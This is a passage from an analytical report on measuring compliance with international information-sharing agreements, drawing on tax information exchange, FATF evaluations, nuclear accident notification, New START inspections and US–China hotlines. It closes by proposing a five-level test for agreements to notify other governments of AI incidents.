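The critic and the OECD roughly agreed on the number but disagreed about whether it mattered. Much of the difference from Johannesen and Zucman's figure probably comes from the definition of a haven. The critic and the OECD counted only agreements between jurisdictions that the OECD had judged deficient in April 2009, while Johannesen and Zucman's 52 havens included places such as Jersey and Guernsey, which were already on the white list.

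By August 2010, 29 jurisdictions had moved up by signing at least 12 agreements. The OECD acknowledged that signing was only a first step, but said the vast majority of the agreements were with countries that had an interest in the information, and that many havens kept signing after reaching 12. The G20 also came to accept that the choice of partner mattered, according to Hedgeweek's *Gibraltar joins OECD tax information exchange white list*. Even if a haven chose its partners well, stopping at 12 covered only about 5% of the roughly 220 countries and territories it could have signed with.

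### Where the money went

Johannesen and Zucman tested whether the agreements, which they call treaties, affected the money in tax havens. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks, gave them figures it doesn't publish. These showed how much the residents of each country held in banks in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from late 2003 to mid-2011. The economists combined them with a list of 1,025 occasions on which a new treaty or a change in a haven's law had made exchange possible. Their basic model was:

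log(deposits) = α + β × signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error

For France and Switzerland, for example, "signed" is 0 until the two can exchange information and 1 from then on. The pair effect controls for whatever stays constant between two places, such as distance or a shared language, and the quarter effect controls for whatever happened everywhere at once, such as the financial crisis. β therefore compares the change in deposits among pairs that signed with the change among pairs that didn't.

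After a treaty between a haven and an ordinary country, deposits fell by about 11% (β = −0.116). Some deposits belong to companies that had no reason to react, so if tax evaders owned half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, their deposits fell by about 22%. Critics who had called the treaties worthless would not have expected such a large drop.

But most of this money seems to have gone to other havens. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country. Suppose French residents hold €100 million in each of ten such havens, and France signs a treaty with one of them. On these estimates, that haven would lose about €11 million and the other nine would gain about €1.2 million each, or €10.8 million altogether. French residents would have almost as much money offshore as before, although the French tax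 authority could ask one more haven for information.

Consistent with this pattern, total deposits across the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the standard and its banks lost 15% of their foreign deposits, while Cyprus signed two and its banks' foreign deposits grew by 60%. Havens therefore had a commercial reason to stop signing treaties once they had 12.

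A general decline in the havens that signed the most treaties could have produced the same figures, so the economists also looked at deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. Treaties had no measurable effect on those deposits. Shell companies are a more serious problem. When a French resident holds a Swiss account through a company in Panama, the statistics list the money as Panama's. Almost a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to other havens. Those deposits also fell when the banking haven signed treaties with countries that aren't havens, so the estimate of 11% may be too low. Some account holders may also have left their money where it was and started declaring it. The economists found no sign of this in Switzerland but couldn't rule it out elsewhere.

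Depositors reacted to new treaties but not to changes in domestic law that had the same legal effect. They may have responded more to the news than to the risk of detection, which was small. A request had to name a taxpayer, so officials needed grounds for suspicion before making one. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of those clients.

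### Asking the governments that receive the answers

In September 2009, the members of the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, a body based at the OECD, agreed to review one another. The first reviews began in March 2010. The reviews cover ten elements, which an OECD table from the first round lists in three groups.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Availability of information | Owners of companies; accounting records; bank records |
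| Access to information | Powers to obtain it; rights and safeguards |
| Exchange of information | Legal instruments; network of agreements; confidentiality; rights and safeguards; timely exchange |

A jurisdiction's network of agreements, which the old scorecard also measured, is now one of ten elements. To satisfy this element, a jurisdiction must be ready to exchange information with every relevant partner, which in practice means any that wants an agreement, so signing with 12 convenient partners is no longer enough.

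Reviewers grade a jurisdiction's law and practice separately. According to the OECD, they decide whether each element of the law is in place, in place but in need of improvement, or not in place. They then rate practice as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and give the jurisdiction an overall rating on the same scale.

Much of the evidence about how jurisdictions exchange information in practice comes from their treaty partners. In the follow-up that began in 2025, the Global Forum sent its members a questionnaire about each jurisdiction under review. The OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026) explains that partners gave statistics on how quickly the jurisdiction had answered them and commented on the quality of its answers. They also judged the requests it had sent, since a vague request can cause a late answer. The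 jurisdiction then replied to the comments and submitted a self-assessment.

The OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) covers the first 39 jurisdictions to complete this process. They received 18,493 requests in 2023 and 2024.

| When the partner got an answer | Share of requests, on average |
|---|---|
| Within 90 days | 70% |
| After 90 days but within six months | 14% |
| Later, or not at all | 16% |

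A request has a sender, a date and a question, so both governments know what is owed and the denominator problem largely disappears. The published average is still ambiguous, because the OECD doesn't specify whether it averaged the jurisdictions' rates or counted all requests together. If one jurisdiction answers all of its 10 requests on time and another answers half of its 990 on time, the average of their two rates is 75%, but 51% of the requests were answered on time. If the published percentages apply to all requests together, nearly 3,000 had no answer after six months.

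A jurisdiction that can't answer within 90 days must tell its partner why. The 39 jurisdictions did so in 74% of such cases, and 11 of them always did. About 8% of all requests (26% of the 30% that were late) may therefore have been late without any explanation. This figure is useful to publish because a partner can plan around a delay it knows about.

Of the 405 comments partners made on these jurisdictions, 70% were positive and 13% raised at least one problem. In the other 17%, the two sides had exchanged nothing, so the relationship was untested. Excluding those, 84% were positive. The jurisdictions settled 36 of the problems directly with the partners concerned, often by fixing a technical fault in communications. Five cases pointed to broader problems. Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had become slower since their last reviews, France was slow to clarify its own requests, and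 Ireland received a recommendation on when it must accept that a request is relevant.

Across everyone in this part of the follow-up, comments rose from 150 in 2021 to 803 in 2025, and the positive share rose from 62% to 79%. The OECD treats this as a sign of good relationships. That may be part of the reason, but 17 members commented for the first time in 2025, and governments with no complaints may have started to comment. Only 53 of the 173 members commented at all. They knew that the jurisdiction they commented on would see their comments and might one day comment on them. This gave them a reason to be polite, so a complaint is probably stronger evidence than praise.

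Overall ratings are high too. The Global Forum has rated 129 members in its second round of reviews. RegFollower reported that 88% of these are compliant or largely compliant, 9% partially compliant and 2% non-compliant. Another 22 have had only their laws reviewed. The OECD's *Global Forum releases latest batch of peer reviews* (2025) explains that Honduras, Madagascar and Mongolia had exchanged too little information for reviewers to judge their practice. If the 22 members reviewed only on their laws are included, about 75% of the members reviewed are rated compliant or largely compliant for law and practice together.

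The recommendations show more of the remaining work than the ratings. The 39 jurisdictions had 217 significant recommendations to deal with.

| Type of recommendation | Total | Addressed, at least provisionally |
|---|---|---|
| Change the law | 76 | 28 (37%) |
| Make the law work in practice | 141 | 41 (29%) |

When a jurisdiction fixes a legal gap, the Global Forum may close the recommendation about that gap and open another that requires evidence that the new law works. It did this for 13 of the 28 legal fixes. In those cases, the government gets credit for passing the law, but the review continues. If a jurisdiction makes no material progress on a recommendation for more than three years, it has to submit a schedule and report every year. The United States is one of the members subject to this requirement.

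This monitoring doesn't normally change a rating. Reviewers do it from documents, whereas a full review usually includes a visit, so a jurisdiction that wants a better rating must ask for a full review. A published rating can be years out of date, so readers should check the age of each rating before comparing two countries.

### One territory's ratings, 2013 to 2025

The British Virgin Islands, a Caribbean territory of the United Kingdom, was among the 29 jurisdictions that moved up after signing 12 agreements, which gave partners the right to request tax information. The first review of its practice covered the three years from July 2009. Tax Research UK's *The BVI's tax information exchange is in chaos* (2013) quotes the reviewers' finding that a "significant proportion" of its replies to partners were incomplete. The office that handled requests was badly organised. Its officials often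 failed to obtain accounting records, largely because they had no clear procedure for using their powers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The Global Forum rates the territory non-compliant |
| August 2015 | After a supplementary review, the rating rises to largely compliant |
| November 2022 | A second full review puts it below largely compliant |
| February 2023 | The European Union adds it to its tax blacklist |
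| October 2023 | The European Union removes it, pending another supplementary review |
| March 2025 | That review rates it partially compliant |

The improvement in 2015 reflected a change in the territory's conduct. It had reorganised the office that handles requests, and the reviewers praised the quality and speed of its answers, according to Hedgeweek. The lower rating in 2022 is harder to interpret because the Global Forum had by then tightened its standard, requiring jurisdictions to know the *beneficial owners* of companies, the people who ultimately own or control them. This requirement is very hard to meet for a territory whose main business is registering companies for foreigners. Its rating could have fallen even if its officials had answered requests as well as before.

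Its officials raised a different objection, telling The BVI Beacon that the European Union had relied on a review that didn't consider recent reforms. The reforms took effect on 1 January 2023, six weeks before the blacklisting. The complaint about timing was fair, and the Global Forum agreed to look again. But the territory left the blacklist because it had secured a new review, well before anyone knew the result. For 17 months, people could have mistaken the removal for proof that the reforms worked. RegFollower (2025) reported that the new rating was only partially compliant.

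### Good laws and poor results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with regional bodies, it organises evaluations in which experts from other governments visit a country. The experts rate technical compliance by checking laws, powers and procedures against 40 recommendations. They separately rate effectiveness by judging 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators use financial intelligence, whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether courts confiscate the proceeds. They grade each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low.

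(By "effectiveness" FATF means only that a country's system produces results, whether or not FATF made the difference.)

FATF's *British Virgin Islands' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2025) reports better ratings for the last four recommendations on which the territory had fallen short, making it compliant or largely compliant with all 40. It is still in enhanced follow-up, the stricter form of monitoring, because of its effectiveness ratings.

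The British Virgin Islands would have scored 100% on a measure that counted only laws. However, 284 Media's *CFATF Flags Deficiencies in BVI’s Measures Against Money Laundering & Terrorist Financing* (2024) reports that the evaluation published that year found few investigations and prosecutions and difficulties in using financial intelligence. The evaluators acknowledged that hurricanes and the COVID-19 pandemic had severely reduced the territory's resources. Transparency International UK's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF) greylisting British Virgin Islands* adds that the authorities had failed to recognise how companies registered there contribute to economic crime abroad. The territory has almost ten companies for every inhabitant. In June 2025 FATF put it on its grey list, which is separate from the OECD's list of 2009 and warns banks of weaknesses in a country's controls.

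The same gap appears worldwide. In April 2022 FATF reported that satisfactory implementation of its recommendations had risen to 76%, from 36% in 2012, but that results on effectiveness were much weaker. Of the countries it had assessed, 52% had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were achieving the intended outcome. Some of this gap exists because recent laws haven't had time to produce many convictions, but a government can also pass a law without paying for investigators.

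### Judgement, politics and preparation

Effectiveness ratings measure the conduct that matters more directly, but they depend more on the evaluators' judgement. Two teams that read the same statute will usually agree about what it covers, but they may disagree about whether 12 convictions in five years are "substantial" for a country of a given size, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder there. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that evaluators made little systematic use of data. FATF tries to limit inconsistency by training evaluators, having outside reviewers read each draft and letting all its members challenge the ratings before publication. These steps can identify a team whose judgements are unusual, but evaluators still don't know how much money is laundered.

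Politics can influence listing decisions, because members make them by consensus and a listing can be costly. FATF took the United Arab Emirates off its grey list in February 2024. Two months later, the European Parliament objected to removing the country from the EU's own list of high-risk jurisdictions. However, FATF publishes its criteria and has grey-listed its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. Membership therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though a more powerful member might have been treated differently.

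Governments also know years ahead when evaluators will visit. Evaluators count only laws in force around the time of the visit, so a government has good reason to pass overdue bills in the months before it. The country keeps the laws afterwards, so this isn't necessarily bad, but the rating may describe the country at its best. Evidence of effectiveness is harder to prepare at short notice because evaluators look at several years of cases, although a ministry can still choose which cases to present.

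FATF changed several of these arrangements for the round of evaluations that began in 2024. Countries now face an evaluation about every six years, whereas the previous round took roughly a decade. Evaluators focus more on each country's main risks and results, and give it a short list of key actions to complete within three years. FATF now considers its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors first for grey-listing, and normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. This partly addresses the complaint that the list fell mostly on poor countries. A change in the number of poor countries on the list after 2024 may therefore reflect the new rule rather than better controls.

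### Account data that nobody has to request

Under agreements to answer requests, a tax authority had to suspect someone before it could ask for their information. Since 2017, a growing number of jurisdictions have exchanged account data automatically under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify customers who are resident abroad and report their balances and income to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the customers' home countries every year.

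The Global Forum also reviews this system, again drawing on what recipients report. It rates the British Virgin Islands "On Track" for exchanging data in practice, according to the OECD, even though four partners, or 6%, rejected more than a quarter of the files it sent them. The overall rating therefore doesn't show how badly the exchange worked for those four. The territory's law received a lower grade, "In Place But Needs Improvement", because of weaknesses in how the territory enforces the rules on banks, the OECD reports. A partner would have much more trouble noticing that a bank had left out an account than noticing a file it couldn't open.

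Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage repeated the test of deposits for the new system in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020). They estimated that the system reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by a little over a tenth, and found signs that money had moved to the United States, the world's largest financial centre, which hasn't joined the standard. Even so, the gap in coverage is much smaller than it was under the twelve-agreement rule.

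Complete data does little for tax collection if nobody uses it. The European Court of Auditors reported in *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) that member states received a growing volume of information but underused it, and that much of it was of limited quality. Unused data can still deter evasion for a while, because some account holders may declare their income knowing that their bank will report it. That deterrent will probably weaken if people learn that their tax office doesn't use the data.

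The sender can't measure this last step, and neither can a reviewer who checks only whether files arrive on time. The receiving tax authority could publish what share of the records it matched to a known taxpayer, how many of those it compared with a tax return, and how much additional tax it then collected. A low match rate could result from bad data from the sender, such as missing tax numbers, or from too few staff at the receiving authority. Readers could tell which only if the authority also published why matches failed.

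## Emergency channels: nuclear accidents and military hotlines

The tax reviewers had 18,493 requests to work from in two years, but an emergency line may carry no messages for a decade. An empty log could mean that there were no emergencies, that nobody was looking after the line, or that a government did not report an emergency. Test messages and independent detection can often show which explanation is true.

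| Why the log is empty | Test messages | Emergencies that outsiders detect |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Answered | None |
| Neglect | Often unanswered | Some, with a late notice or none |
| Concealment | Answered | Some, with no notice and perhaps a denial |

### What governments promised after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, set off a radiation alarm. Swedish scientists used wind data to trace the contamination to the Soviet Union. Moscow announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

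Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any states that an accident may affect. It must then send whatever information it has that would help them limit the harm, such as the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, weather forecasts and monitoring results. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available.

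An assessor could score a notice against this list item by item. But "forthwith" doesn't specify a number of hours, and the duty applies only to accidents in which radioactive material has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets that condition. It may report other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons, but doesn't have to.

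If two parties can't settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. However, a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins the treaty, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so when they signed.

### Fewer than half the contact points confirmed

The IAEA tests the system with exercises at three levels. According to the agency, in the simplest it sends an alert to the contact points, which should respond within a set time at any hour. At the second level, officials practise specific tasks, such as reporting an invented event and uploading simulated radiation readings. The third level is a full simulation, held every three to five years. More than 75 countries took part in the June 2025 exercise, which simulated a 36-hour accident at a Romanian power station, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency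 Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that 42% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51% in 2023. This was the simplest exercise, and its result is the most worrying. The contact points have a legal duty to be available at all times, so this rate is poor. Some officials may have read the message without confirming it, so the share who would have learned of a real accident could be higher.

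The Agency also reports that 119 contact points took part in a communication test in February 2024 and 123 in another that August. If taking part meant confirming the message, the Agency contacted about 290 offices (the average of 121 divided by 0.42). That is more than twice the treaty's 134 parties, which is plausible because a state can name several offices and international organisations have contact points too.

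A single percentage also does not show which offices failed to respond. Suppose 30 of 100 contact points are in countries with nuclear power stations. The rate is 42% if all 30 confirm along with 12 others, and it is also 42% if none of the 30 confirm but 42 others do. The second system would be much more dangerous. The simplest exercise is partly meant to test response times, yet the Agency's account of the 2024 tests gives none. Publishing the share of offices that answered within the set time, separately for countries with and without nuclear power stations, would be more useful.

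Staff shortages may explain some of the silence, because a country that has bought a secure terminal must still pay someone to watch it every night. When governments assessed their own emergency arrangements in 2024, infrastructure scored highest and staffing was one of the two lowest-scoring areas.

The Agency learned of 178 events in 2024 that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. It heard of some from earthquake alerts or the media, so the total isn't a count of notices under the treaty. If the Agency published how many it first heard of from governments, outsiders could roughly check official reporting, as they can with WHO's unofficial outbreak reports.

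### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in almost every European country detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material produced in nuclear reactors and normally absent from the air. IRSN (2018), the French radiation safety institute, reported concentrations from a few millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre to about 0.15, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. These levels were harmless, but the material had spread so widely that the release must have been large, and no state had reported one.

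Olivier Masson of the French institute led the most thorough investigation. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) combined about 1,100 air measurements with 200 measurements of material deposited on the ground. The readings came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

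The stations found almost only ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor would have released other radioactive elements too. This suggested that the source was a reprocessing plant, which separates the materials in spent fuel. Weather models traced the cloud back towards the southern Urals. Romania had recorded some of the highest concentrations, but Masson and colleagues ruled it out as the source. They concluded that the release came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex.

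Mayak also had a possible reason to handle unusually fresh fuel. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that Mayak had been making a radioactive source for a particle-physics experiment. The estimated age of the ruthenium was consistent with that work, and the physicists cancelled the experiment in early 2018 because Mayak could not supply the source. All this evidence is circumstantial, but it fits together well.

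Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs Mayak, denied any incidents at its facilities and said that stations in Europe had measured similar concentrations, according to Chemistry World's *Ruthenium-106 is thought to have escaped from a nuclear reprocessing facility*. In November 2017 Russia's weather service acknowledged very high readings in the southern Urals. The next month officials again denied that Mayak was the source and suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere, according to Inverse's *Radioactive cloud over Europe finally traced to source*. Masson and colleagues also ruled out a satellite.

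Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have breached the treaty. The cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries, so Russia could say the release had no safety significance abroad. Other states could answer that the duty also covers accidents that "may" have such effects, and that nobody at the plant could have been sure in the first hours how far the cloud would travel or how strong it would be. The French institute thought an accident of this size in France would have required protecting people within a few kilometres. This shows the release was serious, but those people would have been inside the country where the accident happened.

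The treaty gave other governments few ways to get an answer, so they could only publish their measurements and keep asking. Its article on further questions applies only to a state that is already providing information about an accident, so a state that denies having one owes no reply under that article. The treaty also gives the Agency no right to inspect the suspected plant. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's opt-out from compulsory settlement of disputes, so no government could take Russia to court without its consent.

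An assessor should record that a release was detected, that nobody gave notice of it, that it has a probable source, and that compliance is unresolved. Leaving the case out because nobody proved a breach would make the reporting record look better than it is. But calling it a breach would assume facts about the accident that only people at the plant know.

The monitoring stations detected a radioactive cloud too weak to harm anyone in Europe, so they would almost certainly detect a dangerous one. An empty log therefore suggests that no very large release has occurred near well-monitored countries. It is much weaker evidence about small accidents or regions with few stations. Only 51 countries regularly shared monitoring data through the Agency's system in 2024.

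### New START's messages and inspections

The United States and Russia built a channel that they used often. Their New START treaty, in force from 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

Under New START, the United States and Russia first declared how many warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers they each had. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), both sides updated these figures every six months, and inspections were meant to verify them. Between updates, they notified each other of changes. For example, the United States had to tell Russia when one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours.

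Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened its front section, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which stayed covered. A count that differed from the declared number was evidence of an error or a lie.

Repeated inspections would probably catch a government that cheated on only a few missiles, even if a single inspection missed it. If the government understated the warheads on 10% of its missiles, an inspector who checked one at random would have a 10% chance of finding a false declaration. Ten checks a year would give a 65% chance of at least one discovery (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and three years of checks would give 96%. These odds assume that the government couldn't move the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived.

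| By | Notifications | Inspections by both sides | Quota for completed treaty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | About 1,800 | 36 | 36 |
| February 2018 | More than 14,700 | 252 | 252 |
| Spring 2020 | 19,852 | 328 | 324 |
| Early 2023 | More than 25,000 | 328 | 432 |

The totals for 2012 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, those for 2018 from the Arms Control Association, and those for 2020 from the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. In the first seven years, the two governments used every inspection the treaty allowed. The treaty set no such quota for notifications, because the number due depended on how often forces moved. But inspectors could compare what they found at a base with the database that the notifications updated.

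Inspections did not settle every dispute. In 2018 Russia complained about how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers to take them out of the count. Both governments could look at the same launcher and still disagree about whether its owner could make it usable again. Inspectors went to declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for anything undeclared. Even so, a declared missile was much easier to check than a laboratory listed in a biological weapons declaration, because nobody has a right to visit the laboratory.

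Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume in the next three years, but the two governments exchanged more than 5,000 notifications in that time. An assessor who looked only at that count would have concluded that the treaty was working. The notifications still had some value, because satellites could check the movements of bombers and submarines, and a government that expected inspectors to return had a reason to report honestly. But satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so each government largely had to trust the other's warhead figures.

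Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. By March it had stopped sending the required notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* records that in June the United States called the suspension unlawful and accused Russia of noncompliance over inspections, notifications and meetings of the treaty's commission. The United States then withheld its own notifications in response. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's weapons limits, but by January 2025 the American government could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

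The end of the notifications was easy to recognise. Until 2020 the two governments had together sent about six a day, so a month without any could hardly mean that no bomber or missile had moved. Silence is much harder to interpret on a line that carries only emergency messages. The governments that run such a line could also use it for routine messages, such as notices of planned exercises or staff changes. Officials would then use the equipment every week, and each government would quickly notice if it failed or the other side stopped replying.

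### Two crises between Washington and Beijing

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts by phone but got no useful response for hours. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, met a senior Chinese diplomat about 12 hours after the collision. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

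The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, and their defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up their own. Both lines were in place by February 2023. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after the balloon had crossed much of the United States. The Pentagon said that Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, had immediately asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister, and that China had declined.

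Some American officials have described such silences as a failure of the line. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that calls to China on a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officers have less freedom than American ones to speak without instructions from Communist Party leaders, so a duty officer might hear the phone and have no authority to answer it. Officials also normally arrange calls on the defence line in advance, which makes it poorly suited to an emergency.

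China's defence ministry did explain why it refused the 2023 call. Its spokesman said that the United States had used force against the balloon and had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The refusal was deliberate, so more staff or better equipment would not have changed it. Some Chinese analysts also object to crisis lines in general, arguing that a reliable line makes American forces more willing to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. A government that believes this may see an unanswered call as useful pressure.

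The unanswered calls after the 2001 collision are harder to interpret. The collision happened on a Sunday morning, and China's leaders may have needed time to find out what their forces had done and agree on what to say. They may also have wanted to control the crew and the aircraft before they talked. Records of routine test calls to the same offices would have helped distinguish these explanations. If the offices normally answered promptly on Sundays, their silence during the crisis was probably deliberate.

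Training and money can fix a badly staffed office but not a government's refusal to answer, so an assessor should record refused calls separately from those that got no reply, along with any reason the other government gave.

### Measuring a line that hardly anyone uses

An assessor can collect test results much faster than real crises occur. If a contact point answers 12 unannounced test calls in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 60 successful calls in a row, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Two crises in 22 years are too few for such an estimate, so an assessor should describe each one instead of calculating a success rate.

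Test messages should arrive without warning, including at night and on public holidays. The Agency planned to share the schedules of its 2025 exercises in advance so that more countries could take part. Advance notice makes sense for training, but an announced exercise may measure how well an office prepares for a known date. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages every hour.

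A quick reply is also weak evidence of readiness if it comes from a clerk who can't reach anyone senior. Some tests should include a question that the duty officer has to pass to a minister's office, and the assessor should time both replies. Longer exercises can reveal other faults, such as monitoring data that a partner can't read or two ministries that each expect the other to send the notice. But they reveal little about whether a government would be willing to report a real accident, because reporting an imaginary one isn't embarrassing.

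Only real crises can test whether governments are willing to use the channel. The assessor should list these crises from public sources before looking at the channel's log, because the log leaves out crises in which nobody tried to call. For each crisis, the assessor should record the times of the first attempt, the first reply, the first useful information and any refusal. Governments may keep these times secret, but both sides have a copy, so each can check the other's account.

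Even a carefully made list will omit crises that only one government knows about. Finding those crises requires detection that the government doesn't control. Europe's air filters provided it for ruthenium, and satellites provided part of it for nuclear forces. AI has no comparable network, so an assessor depends on victims to notice and disclose intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

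## What the cases show, and a test for AI agreements

Radiation monitors can expose a government that hides an accident, but they can't show whether its contact point answers messages or whether its notices are useful. In the other cases too, each measure covers only part of what an assessor needs to know.

| Case | What is counted | Who judges | Is the number owed known? | Are recipients asked? | Can outside evidence contradict a party? | What follows a bad result |
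|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI institutes' network | Joint tests, publications | Nobody formally | No, the members never set one | No public sign of it | Partly | Nothing |
| US–China AI channel | Meetings, so far | Each government | No | Unknown | Only if a victim speaks up | Nothing agreed |
| G7 scores and indexes | Actions and laws in public records | Volunteers, researchers | Only for the promises they select | No | Rarely | Bad publicity |
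| Biological weapons declarations | Annual returns | A UN unit counts them; nobody checks them | Yes for returns, no for their contents | No | Rarely, through defectors or intelligence | Nothing fixed |
| Health regulations | Capacity scores, outbreak dates | Officials, visiting experts | Roughly, from unofficial reports | No | Yes | WHO may tell other governments |
| Civil aviation | Audit answers, accident reports | ICAO's auditors, an airline association | Yes for crashes, no for near misses | No | Yes for crashes | Other states may restrict flights |
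| Tax and money laundering | Answers to requests, laws, results | Experts from other governments | Yes for requests, no for hidden accounts | Yes, on tax | Partly | A low rating or a blacklist |
| Emergency channels | Test replies, notices, inspections | The IAEA or the other party | Yes for tests and inspections, no for emergencies | Only under New START, through inspections | Yes for large radioactive releases | Protests, or the other side stops reporting too |

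Where assessors scored laws and conduct separately, as in aviation and money laundering, governments usually did better on laws. Enforcing a law means paying inspectors every year after parliament has passed it. The AI institutes are an exception. They exchanged code and logs although no text obliged them to, so an assessor who read only the Seoul statement would underrate them.

Assessors knew how many items a party had to share when the events were too visible to hide, like airliner crashes, or when somebody had asked for something, as in a tax request or a test message. AI incidents are seldom that visible, so a right to question the other government is the more practical way to establish that number. Assessors also need to know what each item should contain, as the Soviet declarations on biology showed.

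Outside evidence was most useful when someone had the right to act on it. European governments had excellent measurements of the ruthenium cloud but no way to make Russia explain them. WHO, by contrast, can respond to a newspaper report by sending a health ministry a dated question that the ministry has to answer.

Only the tax reviewers routinely ask recipients what they received, which is surprising because a questionnaire takes little effort. Recipients can judge everything they received, though they can't report on information that never reached them.

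Bad results had the clearest consequences where other governments could withhold something valuable, such as the right to fly to their airports. The same pressure led tax havens to sign agreements with any partners that would bring their total to 12. When Russia stopped sending notices under New START, the United States withheld its own, and both sides knew less. An AI agreement would need a penalty other than withholding information, because a government that has stopped receiving warnings gains little safety by refusing to send them.

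### A test with five indicators

The test below has an indicator for each level of evidence. It is designed for agreements to notify other governments of serious AI incidents, but an assessor could adapt it to shared evaluations.

| Level | Indicator | Evidence needed | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The agreement defines which incidents count and sets a deadline with a starting point | The full text | Anyone, if the parties publish it |
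| Working machinery | Each party staffs a contact point at all hours and requires its companies to report incidents | Duty rosters, delegated powers, domestic law | The party; outsiders can read the law |
| Use | Contact points answer unannounced test messages in time | The time of each message and reply | Both parties |
| Performance against what was owed | Complete, timely and usable notices arrive | Both parties' logs and a separate list of incidents | The parties, an auditor, outside researchers |
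| Effect on the recipient | The recipient does something it would not otherwise have done | Records of its decisions | The recipient |

An assessor can test an agreement's wording before anyone has used it. She could write ten short descriptions of incidents, give them to two lawyers who haven't spoken to each other, and ask which ones require a notice. If the lawyers agree on nine, the threshold is probably clear enough for an assessor to tell when a party has broken the rule. Agreement on only five is about what random guessing would produce.

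The assessor needs to know whether somebody answers at the contact point and what that person can do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said the US–China channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson said in the same article that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which is another reason to time how long a duty officer takes to reach a minister.

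The domestic reporting duty is more useful if someone other than the reporting company checks whether the company reports everything. Outside checks are uncommon in a related area of AI law, the rules on prohibited AI uses. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the rules that provide for monitoring, over half leave it to the regulated party and only 14% name anyone else, such as a certification body or the police.

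The recipient can score each notice against the agreement's list of required facts, and should also record whether it already knew about the incident. A complete notice about an incident already reported in the news meets the duty but is unlikely to change a decision.

To show whether a warning had any effect, the recipient could record within a week what it did in response, such as blocking an address, warning hospitals or doing nothing. If officials waited until the annual review, they could too easily misremember a routine software update as a response to the warning.

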